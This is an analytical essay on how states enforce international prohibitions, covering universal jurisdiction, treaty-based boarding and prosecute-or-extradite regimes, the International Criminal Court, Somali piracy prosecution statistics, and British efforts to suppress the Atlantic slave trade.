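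Roth's reply does not settle the complaint about selectivity, which people now make on behalf of weaker states. *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* (2026) reports that 45.9% of universal jurisdiction trials between 1961 and 2017 had African defendants, and that critics accuse Western states of ignoring Western abusers. The figure alone does not prove bias, because it also depends on where atrocities happened and where the suspects fled. But a state that rarely has to fear foreign courts can more easily support their power over others. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, complained in 2008 that powerful countries were using universal jurisdiction to indict weaker ones. A Spanish judge had just indicted forty Rwandan army officers, so Kagame was also defending his own army. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is resisting foreign bullying or protecting its criminals, and many do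 both.

### When the responsible state is the offender

Leaving enforcement to the state with authority works badly when that state profits from the offence. Scott left the owners of the *Louis* to French justice, but France was slow to act. U.S. Reports' *Documents relating to the Slave-trade* reprints an 1825 report in which a US House committee accused France of tolerating a trade it had promised the other European powers it would end. An earlier committee had concluded in 1822 that the trade was larger than ever, and expected no real decrease while slavers could still find protection under any country's flag.

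The position lets states that suffer direct injury enforce a prohibition, but in the hardest cases no such state is able to. Slavers took people from African societies that had no warships off their coasts and no standing in European courts. When a government massacres its own citizens, the only state affected is the one responsible.

Defenders can answer that letting outsiders step in would cause worse trouble. Kontorovich gives the example of the US invasion of Panama to bring its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to trial. Even a court case over a ship could strain relations. In 1822 the American judge Joseph Story heard the case of a supposedly French slave ship, *La Jeune Eugénie*. Kontorovich writes that Story thought universal jurisdiction was available but declined to use it because France objected. On this view, some crimes go unpunished so that states can live in peace. Leaving a slave ship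 alone harms the people in its hold, whether stepping in would lead to war or only to a diplomatic protest. The defenders' reason is serious when war is the likely result, but much weaker when the result is a protest.

The House committee's more constructive answer was to ask for consent. Any two states could agree to treat the slave trade as piracy between themselves, and others could join until all the maritime powers had done so. This is consistent with Marshall's reasoning, since a nation can give up its own rights. The committee also noted that an earlier report had used *Le Louis* to reassure Americans who distrusted Britain, because Scott's ruling showed that Britain claimed no right of search in peacetime except where other nations granted it. So Scott's restraint may have made agreement a little easier. But even Britain and the United States had trouble completing such a treaty.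 They negotiated one in 1824, and the Senate approved it with changes. Britain accepted all but one of the changes, and the president put the matter on hold. Britain later lost patience with some other countries and seized their slave ships without consent.

For modern atrocities, Kissinger proposed that the United Nations Security Council set up a special tribunal, as it had for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, if a government did not truly represent its people or its courts could not handle the crimes. The Council would also define which crimes the tribunal could try and how, so these decisions would no longer rest with individual magistrates. But any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto a tribunal for its own crimes or those of an ally, so the proposal would mainly hold weaker states to account.

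## The case for shared powers granted by treaty

In treaty-based enforcement, states consent in advance to let others act on stated conditions. The agreements that the House committee wanted on the slave trade are an example. Britain's nineteenth-century treaties of this kind let its navy seize other countries' slave ships, but the captors had to bring the ships before mixed commissions, which were courts with judges from two states.

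Kontorovich calls this "delegated jurisdiction", in a passage that the African Union paper quotes. Each member lends the others part of its authority, so a British captain who seized a Spanish slave ship acted as Spain's agent. Marshall could have accepted this, since he thought only Spain could give up its rights. Delegation also meets Lord Browne-Wilkinson's condition for trying foreigners, which is that their own state agreed beforehand.

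Supporters think such treaties keep most of the reach of universal enforcement. If nearly every state joins, a shipowner gains little by changing flags, and a suspect has few places to go. But the treaties don't let any state act on its own judgment. A captain who wants to search a foreign ship must get permission, report what she finds, and expect her government to pay compensation for her mistakes. A ruler who needs another government's agreement also has fewer of the pretexts that Vattel feared.

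States have used four main mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Who consents | Who acts | Who tries the offender | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding by consent | The flag state, case by case or in advance | The state that asked to board | The flag state, unless it passes the case on | The flag state, by refusing |
| Prosecute or extradite | Each state that joins the treaty | The state where the suspect turns up | That state, or one to which it extradites him | Other states may ask for the suspect but cannot veto a trial |
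| International Criminal Court | Each state that joins the court | The court's prosecutor, with help from national police | The court | The accused, or a state that is handling the case itself |
| Security Council authorisation | Every UN member, by joining the UN | The states that the Council authorises | Usually a national court | Any permanent member, by veto |

### Boarding with the flag state's consent

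A Dutch captain who suspects that a Panamanian freighter is carrying cocaine can seek permission to board it under Article 17 of the 1988 UN drug convention. Her government asks the office Panama has named for such requests to confirm that the ship is Panamanian and then to permit a boarding. Panama may let her search the ship and, if she finds drugs, take action against the crew and cargo. It may also attach conditions. Panama has to answer quickly, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't oblige it to agree.

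A later treaty on maritime terrorism has a more detailed procedure. In 1985 four Palestinian gunmen who had boarded the Italian liner *Achille Lauro* as passengers hijacked it off Egypt. Piracy normally requires an attack by one ship on another, so lawyers disagreed over whether this was piracy. States responded with a 1988 convention that made hijacking a ship a separate crime. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States proposed a protocol to add terrorist offences, including the transport of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Beckman (2026), in *International Crimes Conventions and the Safety and Security of Maritime Navigation*, recalls speculation that the United States wanted to board suspect ships without the flag state's consent. Negotiators spent more than three years on the text and kept the consent requirement.

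Under Article 8bis of the protocol, which the Centre for International Law reprints in *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, a flag state can let another state board its ship, do the boarding itself, board jointly with the other state, or refuse permission. A boarding party may search the ship and question the people on it, but it needs further permission to detain them. The flag state keeps the right to prosecute, though it may let another state with jurisdiction under the treaty do so. The rule on compensation for an unfounded search is much like the one in the Law of the Sea convention.

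Consent to a boarding can also mean less than Kontorovich's idea of agency suggests. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* includes a Danish declaration that permission to board means only that Denmark will not complain of a breach of its sovereignty. Under the declaration, Danish officials cannot authorise another state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf. A foreign navy that boards a Danish ship must therefore rely on its own country's law for its legal powers.

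Flag states often have little reason to refuse. An opinion piece in The Maritime Executive says that they commonly agree when they have no real connection with the vessel. Its example is the tanker *Centuries*, which the United States intercepted in December 2025, apparently with Panama's permission. An owner who registers a ship in a country only for convenience may get no protection from its government.

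### Prosecute or extradite

The treaties on aircraft hijacking (1970) and torture (1984) deal with suspects who have reached a member's territory. Beckman sets out the pattern they share with the 1988 shipping convention. The members agree on a definition of the offence and make it a serious crime in their own law. They give their courts jurisdiction over offences committed on their territory or by their nationals, and over any suspect on their territory whom they do not extradite. A state where a suspect is found must take him into custody and either extradite him or hand the case to its prosecutors.

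In Beckman's example, four Filipinos hijack a Chinese ship in Malaysian waters and hold three Indonesian sailors for ransom. Two of the hijackers later fly to Singapore, where immigration officers recognise them. Singapore has no link to the crime, which was not piracy because it happened in Malaysian waters rather than on the high seas. But Singapore has joined the 1988 convention, so it must prosecute the men or extradite them, perhaps to China or the Philippines. Beckman calls this "quasi-universal jurisdiction" among the members, though it gives their navies no new power to stop ships.

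The duty is weaker than it sounds. A state that keeps a suspect only has to submit his case to its prosecutors, who decide as they would for any other grave crime. They may properly drop a weak case, so a government that wants to protect him can pretend that the case is weak. The 2005 protocol also lets a state refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for his religion, nationality or political opinions. This helps prevent show trials, but it also gives an unwilling government another excuse to refuse extradition. The government would still have to submit the case to its own prosecutors.

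Torture is the harder test of this mechanism because the treaty covers only torture that involves public officials. A government that joins accepts that foreign courts may try its own police and soldiers. Kontorovich's account of piracy, in which states gave up robbers they had no wish to defend, would suggest that few governments would agree to this. Most have joined, though joining places little burden on a government until another member arrests one of its officials.

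These treaties depend on the suspect travelling. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, a legal guide to a proposed weapons treaty, distinguishes "conditional" universal jurisdiction, which requires the suspect's presence, from "absolute" jurisdiction, which does not. It finds little or no support among states for absolute jurisdiction. It also quotes Gilbert Guillaume, a president of the International Court of Justice, who thought piracy was the only true case of universal jurisdiction in international law.

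### Complementarity at the International Criminal Court

States that join the International Criminal Court, which opened in The Hague in 2002, let it try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes committed on their territory or by their nationals. They did not want it to replace their own courts, so under the rule of complementarity, the court may take a case only if the states with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute it.

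Suppose soldiers from a member state of the International Criminal Court massacre villagers. If the state investigates honestly and puts the commanders on trial, the court must not take the case. If the state holds a sham trial to protect them, or if its courts have collapsed, the court's prosecutor can act. The state and the accused may both argue that the case belongs in the national courts, and the International Criminal Court's judges decide.

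Sharing enforcement powers by treaty deals with a problem with universal jurisdiction. When a Spanish court tries a foreign general, Spain decides for itself that the general's own country has failed to act. At the International Criminal Court, judges from many countries make that decision under rules that the member states accepted beforehand. The court can still choose its cases badly, and it has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest suspects.

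### Authorisation by the Security Council

Every state that joins the United Nations agrees to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can authorise states to do things that would otherwise be illegal, such as boarding a ship against its flag state's wishes or using force inside another country. *Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations* (2017) lists Council resolutions among five regular legal grounds for policing at sea, along with flag-state consent and the right of visit. The Council can limit an authorisation to a particular area, purpose and period, as it did when it let foreign navies chase pirates into Somali waters.

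The Council can therefore grant all three powers (to punish, to seize and to use force), even against a state that has refused to join any treaty on the subject. That state has consented only indirectly, by joining the UN, perhaps decades earlier. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the Council has the same weakness as the tribunals that Kissinger proposed. But the veto also stops one great power from using the Council against another.

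### The Harvard Sussex draft

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 mostly bind states. The chemical treaty also makes each member punish its own nationals for offences anywhere in the world. But neither treaty requires a member to prosecute a foreigner who made such weapons in another country, and neither has rules on extradition. In *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, Meselson and Robinson (2004) proposed a treaty that would require members to prosecute or extradite suspects. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on these weapons that they directed, began work on the draft in 1996 and published it in 1998.

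The *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* would make it an offence knowingly to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use a biological or chemical weapon. It would also cover people who build a weapons factory, order or help others to make the weapons, or threaten to use them. Work that the two existing treaties allow, such as research on protection, would stay legal. A reasonable belief that the work was allowed would be a defence, but an official's position or orders would not. The commentary makes an exception for heads of state and some other senior officials while they are in office.

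Suppose an engineer helps his government make nerve gas and later flies to a conference in Lisbon. If Portugal had joined the treaty and received a tip that he was there, it would have to investigate. If the evidence was good enough, it would have to detain him and then extradite him or submit his case to its prosecutors. His own government could ask for him back, but Portugal could refuse and let a Portuguese court try him.

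The draft's supporters differ on how far this duty goes. Meselson and Robinson write that it covers anyone on a member's territory, wherever he committed the offence. The commentary says that members must claim universal jurisdiction only over the actual use of the weapons, which would exclude the engineer. The draft's text supports Meselson and Robinson's reading, because its rule for suspects who are present applies to every offence on the list.

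Meselson and Robinson wrote that offenders would be regarded as *hostes humani generis*, the old phrase for pirates, but their treaty would grant much less power than the law of piracy does. It would not let anyone board a ship or enter another country, so the engineer would be safe from arrest as long as he stayed at home. They hoped the risk of arrest abroad would deter people from such work.

The Netherlands presented the proposal to a European Union working group in January 2002, and the delegations agreed to send it to their governments. Britain included the idea among eleven possible measures against biological weapons that April, and in November it told a parliamentary committee that it was ready to see the draft taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought that the UN General Assembly's legal committee might agree on a text within a year, but it never did. The programme published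 the draft again in 2011, and the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* says that no international law yet makes individuals criminally liable for what the two weapons treaties forbid.

Governments may have thought they had already done enough. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw the making and possession of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons by non-state groups. The commentary objects that the resolution has no rules on jurisdiction or extradition and does not apply to officials. For some governments, leaving officials out was probably an advantage. Russia met similar resistance when it promoted a separate treaty on chemical and biological terrorism. According to UN Geneva (2016), the United States said Russia had not convinced a number of states that the law had a gap.

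### States that stay out

The states that matter most may stay out of a treaty, which keeps their ships beyond its reach. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 54 parties to the 2005 protocol, including Panama, Greece and the United States but not China, India, Russia or Liberia. The 1988 convention has 167 parties, but they don't include every state where hijackers might land. Beckman counts 58 sailors abducted in 2016 and early 2017 in and around the Sulu and Celebes Seas, which lie between the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia. Indonesia has joined neither the 1988 convention nor the 1979 treaty on hostage-taking, so neither treaty obliges it to prosecute or extradite kidnappers who land there.

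Shipowners can also try to move to a flag outside the arrangement. The crew of the tanker *Bella 1* refused a boarding and fled across the Atlantic, and on the way they painted a Russian flag on the hull and claimed the ship was Russian. American forces boarded it anyway in January 2026. The Law of the Sea convention bars a ship from changing flags during a voyage, except after a real sale or change of registry. But an owner who plans ahead can re-register in port.

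Supporters reply that members can make joining worthwhile by offering trade or port access. The best example is a set of agreements that the United States made with individual flag states to search their ships for weapons of mass destruction. Liberia signed one in February 2004, and Panama followed in May. The Los Angeles Times article *Panama to Sign Shipping Accord* reported that American and European ports were threatening to turn away thousands of Panamanian ships under new security rules. Panama's registry then held 26% of the world's fleet, and the country's maritime industry brought in about $300 million a year.

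The port rules were separate from the boarding agreement, so this doesn't prove that Panama signed to keep its access. But Panama had a strong reason to please the United States. Offers of access work best when they come from a country with a large market, and a small state may not feel free to refuse them. The agreement also lets Panama ask to board American ships, but that right is of little use to a country without an ocean-going navy.

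Prosecute-or-extradite treaties can reach citizens of states that never joined. If an Indonesian hijacks a Chinese ship and lands in Singapore, Singapore must prosecute or extradite him, even if Indonesia objects. Delegation can explain this because China is a member and can lend Singapore its authority over a Chinese ship. But delegation cannot explain how a member can try a foreign official for torturing his fellow citizens at home if their state never joined the torture convention. No state with a link to the crime has lent any authority, so the members are in effect using universal jurisdiction, which again raises the worry about show trials.

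### States that refuse or withdraw

Treaty members can also refuse requests to board their ships. A corrupt official in a flag state can turn down every request, and a slow one can do almost as much harm. At 15 knots, a freighter covers 60 nautical miles in four hours. The 2005 protocol's boarding rules stop at the edge of a coastal state's territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from shore, so a ship can enter those waters and avoid being boarded under the protocol while the navy waits for an answer.

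Some agreements therefore treat silence as consent. The Arms Control Association reports that under the American agreements with Liberia and Panama, a boarding may go ahead if a request gets no answer within two hours. The 2005 protocol has a similar rule with a four-hour limit, but it applies only to flag states that have chosen it, and they can drop it at any time. The four hours begin when the flag state acknowledges the request. It must do so immediately, but if it never does, the four hours might never begin. Members can also give permission in advance for all their ships.

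Presumed consent helps when a government answers late or not at all, but not when it promptly refuses. Some governments also reject any presumption of consent. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Belize declared under a Caribbean drug agreement that nobody may board its ships on the high seas without its express written consent.

It is hard to tell how much these arrangements achieve. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* says supporters of the American-led programme behind the weapons agreements believe that boarding agreements and joint exercises have improved cooperation. Early critics doubted that anyone could measure the programme's effectiveness or keep participation even.

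A state can also leave a treaty. The 1988 drug convention requires a year's notice, so a government that planned to protect traffickers could announce its departure and wait. Treaty drafters can make leaving less useful. A state that quits the International Criminal Court remains answerable for crimes committed while it was a member. The Philippines left in 2019, but its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in 2025 on the court's warrant, over killings from before the withdrawal. The Harvard Sussex draft has no withdrawal clause, which would make it hard to leave under the general law of treaties, but might also have made some governments less willing to join.

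## How often states have used the power to punish pirates

Supporters of universal enforcement expect that if every state may punish an offence, some state will. Piracy is the best test of this. Every state's right to punish pirates is settled, so doubts about the law can't explain a shortage of trials. Shipping bodies also record attacks, which lets researchers compare the number of trials with the number of attacks. Nobody can do that for torture or war crimes, because the officials who commit these crimes usually try to hide them.

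### One trial for every 68 attacks

Kontorovich and Art (2010) made this comparison for 1998 to 2009 in *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy*. They started with more than four thousand incident reports, mainly from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Over two-thirds of the attacks happened in ports or other waters under a coastal state's sovereignty, where the law of piracy does not apply. That left 1,158 attacks, including failed ones, that any state could have punished.

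They then searched the agency's monthly reports, American naval intelligence bulletins and the press for trials by states with no link to the attack. An attack counted as prosecuted once a state began criminal proceedings, regardless of the verdict or the number of men charged. They found 17 such cases.

| Period | Attacks any state could punish | Prosecuted under universal jurisdiction | Share |
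|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 754 | 4 | 0.53% |
| 2008–2009 | 404 | 13 | 3.22% |
| Whole period | 1,158 | 17 | 1.47% |

Two of the four early cases were in China, which arrested the pirates when they brought stolen ships into its ports. The third was in India, whose navy caught the hijackers of the *Alondra Rainbow*, a Japanese-owned ship carrying $14 million worth of aluminium. In 2003 a Mumbai court sentenced fifteen men to seven years in prison, and observers celebrated the case as the first modern piracy trial. Two years later, after the ship's master had refused to identify the men in court, an appeal court acquitted them all. The fourth case was in Kenya, which in 2006 tried ten Somalis captured by an American warship.

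The rate rose sixfold when piracy off Somalia surged in 2008 and more than twenty countries sent warships. Kontorovich and Art write that no country in modern times had previously sent its navy outside its own region specifically to deal with pirates. Kenya took twelve of the thirteen new cases and Yemen took the other. None of the countries patrolling from outside the region held a universal jurisdiction trial at home in those two years.

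Shipowners leave many attacks unreported because a report can raise their insurance costs and delay the ship, so the true rate was probably lower than these percentages. But universal jurisdiction is a fallback, and few such trials would be needed if the states with links to the attacks were prosecuting pirates themselves. Mostly, they don't seem to have been. Local authorities are recorded as investigating fewer than 150 of the 1,158 cases, although the records' coverage of domestic cases is patchy. By comparison, police in the United States solve about 27% of reported robberies.

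A pirate's risk of trial over a whole career was also higher than the risk per attack. A crew that made ten attacks, each with a 3.2% chance of leading to a trial, would have about a 28% chance of facing at least one. But the risk also accumulates for robbers on land, whose chance of trial per robbery is much higher.

### Whose interests were at stake

Courts in several more countries tried Somali pirates after 2009, often announcing their first use of universal jurisdiction. In *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, Kontorovich (2019) found that almost all of these countries had their own interest in the attack, though the usual grounds for jurisdiction often did not cover that interest.

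The main reason was that many companies sail their ships under flags of convenience, registering them in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which have no ocean-going navies and are in no position to prosecute attacks on those ships. When pirates seized the *Samho Jewelry* in 2011, South Korean commandos stormed it and South Korea put the surviving pirates on trial. The tanker flew Malta's flag, but a Korean company operated it and Koreans were the largest group in the crew. Even so, South Korea first tried to persuade Oman or another state in the region to hold the trial. Germany, Japan and the United Arab Emirates likewise tried pirates who had attacked foreign-flagged ships that their own companies owned or operated.

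Other countries prosecuted because the pirates had shot at their warships. The Seychelles and India convicted more than a hundred men in such cases. The United States prosecuted 28 Somali pirates, but according to Kontorovich, only one of them faced a completed universal jurisdiction charge. That man had already been indicted for attacking an American warship when prosecutors added a charge for an earlier attack on a Danish-owned ship.

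Garrod (2019), in *The Emergence of “Universal Jurisdiction” in Response to Somali Piracy*, counted people instead of attacks. Matthew Garrod, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, found 1,248 suspects whom 23 states had prosecuted, or detained with a view to prosecution, between 2006 and 2016. His figures can be regrouped by the reason each state had for acting:

| Where the suspects were | Suspects | Share |
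|---|---|---|
| Somalia, their own country | 419 | 34% |
| Kenya, the Seychelles, Mauritius and Yemen, acting for the states that captured them | 313 | 25% |
| States that had sent warships, usually after harm to their own ships, companies or people | 274 | 22% |
| Other cases in the region, involving the prosecuting state's own ships, citizens or waters | 242 | 19% |

Fewer suspects stood trial. As far as Garrod knew, the 419 in Somalia were still waiting for a trial, and the Maldives had sent all 41 of its suspects home. This helps explain Kontorovich's much lower total of just over 400 pirates prosecuted in at least fifteen countries.

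Kontorovich and Garrod agree that states rarely spend money on punishing pirates who have done them no harm, but they disagree about the quarter of suspects in the table's second row. Kontorovich accepts the trials in Kenya, the Seychelles and Mauritius as true universal jurisdiction, although he calls it "universality for hire". Garrod sees those countries as agents of the navies that captured the suspects, because they took suspects only from partners with which they had agreements, and often only from certain waters. He concludes that no state has used universal jurisdiction in the strict sense against Somali pirates. He also faults Kontorovich and Art for treating a case as universal whenever the prosecuting state's own ships and citizens had not been harmed.

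On the legal question, Kontorovich has the better argument. In April 2009, for example, France handed eleven men over to Kenya for trial for an attack on a Liberian-flagged ship. Unless France had some other link to the attack, it had no ordinary jurisdiction to pass on, and Kenya needed the universal rule to try them. Garrod also defines a state's interests very broadly, to include its trade and economy. A Dutch appeal court he cites said the Netherlands has an economic interest in undisturbed shipping, but nearly every country could claim the same interest in nearly every pirate attack. Such a broad definition makes it hard to disprove the finding that states act only when they have an interest.

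The disagreement matters less for whether the power gets used. If Garrod is right, the rate that Kontorovich and Art calculated was too high.

### What happened to a captured suspect

A foreign navy may seize a pirate boat on the high seas and arrest the people aboard. Before June 2008, Somali pirates could escape by reaching Somali territorial waters. That month the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1816, which let cooperating navies follow them there. The resolution covered only navies that had permission from Somalia's transitional government, and that permission had to be reported to the UN (Roach 2010, *Countering Piracy off Somalia*). In December the Council also authorised operations in Somalia itself, which Britain and the United States took to include action on land.

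The next problem is evidence. The suspects may have thrown their weapons overboard and may say they were fishing. Guns and a boarding ladder, if they still have them, suggest that they were planning an attack but don't prove that they attacked a particular ship. The witnesses are sailors from several countries, and their ship has left for its next port. The location of the attack matters too. Kenyan officials told Roach that they could try pirates caught in Somali territorial waters only if the attack had taken place farther out.

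The Dutch government then has to find a court. Kontorovich quotes a survey of 33 officials involved in such work, which found that the first question after almost every incident was whether anyone wanted to prosecute, and the answer was often no. Governments worried about the cost of interpreters, foreign witnesses and long imprisonment, and some may also have feared that the pirates would claim asylum after the trial. Hamburg's chief prosecutor said that German courts should not act as "World Police" and would need a well-defined German interest to take a case.

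If no country would try the suspects, the navy that caught them usually destroyed their weapons and let them go. In December 2009 the Dutch navy released a group of suspects, even though their victims had photographed them, because the European Union could not find a state to try them. A Danish warship once freed seventeen of its twenty-five captives for the same reason. Garrod cites a UN adviser's estimate that navies released about 90% of the suspects they caught.

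Some navies could send their captives to Kenya or the Seychelles for trial. The Law of the Sea convention mentions trial only in the courts of the state that made the seizure, but Kenya's High Court relied on the convention to uphold the country's first conviction of pirates captured by a foreign navy. Gathii (2010) reports in *Kenya's Piracy Prosecutions* that the cases that followed joined a huge backlog, and that witnesses had often left the country. Most defendants had no right to a free lawyer, since Kenya guaranteed one only for crimes that carried the death penalty. Gathii also reports that in one case the accused told the court they had not eaten for 48 hours. Appeal courts in Kenya and the Seychelles later acquitted seventeen men each, which at least suggests that the courts were not convicting everyone the navies sent them. Some of those convicted in the region served their sentences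 in Somalia.

### Who paid for the trials

Wealthy countries paid Kenya and the Seychelles to try pirates whom they would not try themselves. In 2009 the European Union promised Kenya €1.74 million for a programme that it ran with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The money paid for prosecutors' offices, interpreters, travel for witnesses and a better prison in Mombasa. Donors also built courtrooms and prisons elsewhere in the region, and in January 2010 the UN set up a trust fund to help pay for trials and detention.

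The payments spread the cost of the trials but made enforcement depend on donors. In spring 2010 Kenya announced that it would take no more suspects, complaining that its partners had not given the help they had promised. A member of the parliamentary defence committee cited missing funds for the prison's water and sewage system. The United States and Germany, which had relied on Kenya, soon brought charges themselves. That April the Security Council called on all states to share the burden. By June, after talks about more money, Kenya had reportedly agreed to take new cases again.

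Governments were reluctant to pay to protect ships from pirates long before the Somali crisis. In the early twentieth century, British-owned ships carried Chinese passengers and goods through waters full of pirates. Britain was then the strongest naval power in the world, but according to Kontorovich it made the shipping companies pay for their own protection and threatened to withdraw its forces if they refused. The companies sued to get their money back and lost.

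### Why the attacks fell

Somali piracy collapsed soon after its peak in 2011. The figures below for 2006 to 2009 are Kontorovich and Art's count of high-seas attacks off East Africa. The later figures come from the International Maritime Bureau, a shipping industry body, and cover attacks by Somali pirates, including those in territorial waters. The two sets are therefore not strictly comparable.

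| Year | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 18 |
| 2007 | 33 |
| 2008 | 117 |
| 2009 | 204 |
| 2010 | 219 |
| 2011 | 237 |
| 2012 | 75 |
| 2013 | 15 |
| 2014 | 11 |
| 2015 | 0 |

Naval patrols cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks kept rising for three years after the warships arrived. The patrols protected the busiest route, through the Gulf of Aden, and the pirates moved out into the Indian Ocean. They used captured vessels as mother ships, which let small boats attack more than 1,000 kilometres from the coast, across an area too large for any fleet to watch.

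Meanwhile, merchant ships became harder to capture. Crews put up razor wire, sailed faster through dangerous waters and prepared strongrooms where they could lock themselves in until help came. More ships also carried private armed guards, and pirates are not known to have hijacked any ship with such guards during those years. The bureau's figures fit this explanation. Somali pirates captured 49 ships in 219 attacks in 2010, but only 28 in 237 attacks in 2011, so their success rate fell from about 22% to 12%. Attacks dropped sharply in 2012, as one would expect if the people financing the voyages were losing money.

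Trials probably helped, mainly by keeping pirates off the water. By 2012 more than a thousand suspects were in foreign jails or before foreign courts, according to a scholar whom Garrod quotes. If there were only a few thousand active pirates, that was a serious loss. It is harder to believe that trials deterred the rest, since navies were releasing nine out of ten captives. The northern region of Puntland also built up a coastal police force, and some towns turned against the gangs. Since most of these changes came within about two years, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

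Kontorovich and Art's data include 75 high-seas attacks in the Strait of Malacca, between Indonesia and Malaysia, in 2000 and none in 2009. American officials had raised the idea of sending forces, but Indonesia and Malaysia refused because they feared for their sovereignty. The two countries and Singapore started coordinated patrols in 2004. Kontorovich notes that prosecutions in the region almost never needed universal jurisdiction, since the coastal states brought them. State-based enforcement worked there because the coastal governments had both the means and a good reason to act, whereas Somalia's government had the motive but lacked the ships and courts.

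Somali piracy has since returned. The Security Council's authorisation to enter Somali waters lapsed in March 2022 after Somalia declined to renew its consent. In December 2023, while many warships were protecting Red Sea shipping from Yemen's Houthi movement, pirates hijacked the Maltese-flagged *Ruen*. Indian commandos retook it three months later and brought 35 men to Mumbai for trial under India's 2022 anti-piracy law. The case fits Kontorovich's pattern because the pirates had fired on an Indian warship. In November 2025 attackers boarded the tanker *Hellas Aphrodite* far off the Somali coast. The crew locked themselves in until a European warship arrived, but the pirates had already left.

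The bureau counted 116 incidents worldwide in 2024, about a quarter of the 2010 total. The number rose in 2025, largely because of thefts from ships in the Singapore Strait. Much of that strait lies in territorial waters, so universal jurisdiction would not cover many of those thefts.

### Why the power has caused so little conflict

States have seldom quarrelled over the use of the power to punish pirates, even though it lets any navy seize foreign ships and any court imprison their crews. One reason is that no government supported the accused. Somalia's transitional government asked for foreign help and welcomed the arrest of its citizens. Shipowners and flag states were the victims, so they were unlikely to object when a foreign navy rescued their vessels. The legal definition of piracy also excludes attacks by government ships, which are the cases most likely to start a war.

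Governments were still careful about setting a precedent. Indonesia, with its own crowded straits in mind, insisted that resolution 1816 could not become the basis of a new rule of customary law. The patrols might have gone much less smoothly if the pirates had sailed from a country with a strong government that objected to foreign warships, as Indonesia and Malaysia did.

Trials were rare, which is another reason they caused little conflict between states. In the 1830s a British naval officer, Captain Trotter, tracked down pirates who had robbed an American ship, and Britain sent them to the United States for trial. According to Kontorovich, this was so unusual that the defence lawyer speculated about the captain's "mysterious" motives. The lack of conflict is therefore little evidence of what would happen if states used the power often.

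Efforts to stop pirates have led to serious mistakes. In 2012 two Italian marines guarding the tanker *Enrica Lexie* shot dead two Indian fishermen, whom they said they had taken for pirates. India arrested the marines, Italy claimed that only it could try them, and the dispute lasted nine years. The marines were defending a ship, so the shooting was not an abuse of universal jurisdiction, but it shows how much trouble mistaking someone for a pirate can cause.

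Governments have also stretched the definition of piracy. Garrod writes that in the early nineteenth century Britain and the United States defined it as they saw fit, which let them execute pirates without trial, sink their ships and destroy their bases on land. An earlier and worse case came in 1705, when England and Scotland shared a queen but had separate courts. The Scots tried an English captain, Thomas Green, for robbing a Scottish ship. Kontorovich explains that the court avoided the difficult question of its jurisdiction by treating piracy as a crime that any nation could punish. Anti-English feeling was strong, and the Scots hanged Green and two of his men, although sailors from the ship they had supposedly robbed swore that other pirates had taken it.

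Russia tried something similar in 2013, when Greenpeace campaigners attempted to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russian forces seized their Dutch-flagged ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, and investigators charged the thirty people aboard with piracy. The definition of piracy requires an attack on another ship, and a fixed platform isn't a ship. Russia soon reduced the charge to hooliganism and later released them all. An international tribunal ruled in favour of the Netherlands in 2015. The narrow definition gave the Dutch a clear legal answer, but the crew still spent about two months in jail.

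## How the Atlantic slave trade was suppressed

Governments that profit from a trade have little reason to sign a treaty that would end it. Supporters of treaty-based enforcement therefore have to show that treaties can still stop a profitable trade. Others think stopping one requires a dominant power willing to act without consent. The Atlantic slave trade is the best historical test, because Britain had the world's strongest navy and spent sixty years trying both treaties and enforcement without consent.

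Britain began with its own slave trade, which Parliament banned in 1807. Britain dominated the business at the time. Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. But the ban applied only to British subjects, so slavers from other countries could take over the business, and planters in Cuba and Brazil could still buy workers when planters in Jamaica could not. Martinez writes in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* that the British planters who had fought the ban soon wanted their government to stop other countries' slave trade too.

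### The Vienna declaration

While Britain was at war with Napoleon, it needed no other state's agreement to stop foreign slave ships. British captains used the wartime right of search to seize American, Spanish, Portuguese and other slave ships and take them to British courts. That right ended with the war. In July 1816 the government admitted that peacetime searches were illegal, and the court in *Le Louis* confirmed this the next year.

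By then the British public was demanding action. The 1814 peace treaty had allowed French slavers five more years of trade, and about three-quarters of a million people, in a country of some twelve million, signed petitions against it. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, had little enthusiasm for the cause and remarked privately that "Morals were never well taught by the sword." He tried bribes instead, but France turned down cash or a West Indian island, and Spain turned down a loan of ten million Spanish dollars. Portugal, which depended on Britain for money and military support, agreed in January 1815 to stop slave trading north of the equator, though most of its trade went to Brazil, which lies to the south.

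In February 1815 the European powers meeting at the Congress of Vienna issued a joint declaration against the slave trade. It called the trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality", but let each government choose when to end it and gave nobody the power to search a ship or try a slaver. Russia, Austria and Prussia supported Britain, which was easy because they had no significant maritime empires. France, Spain and Portugal had colonies that bought slaves, and they resisted anything firmer.

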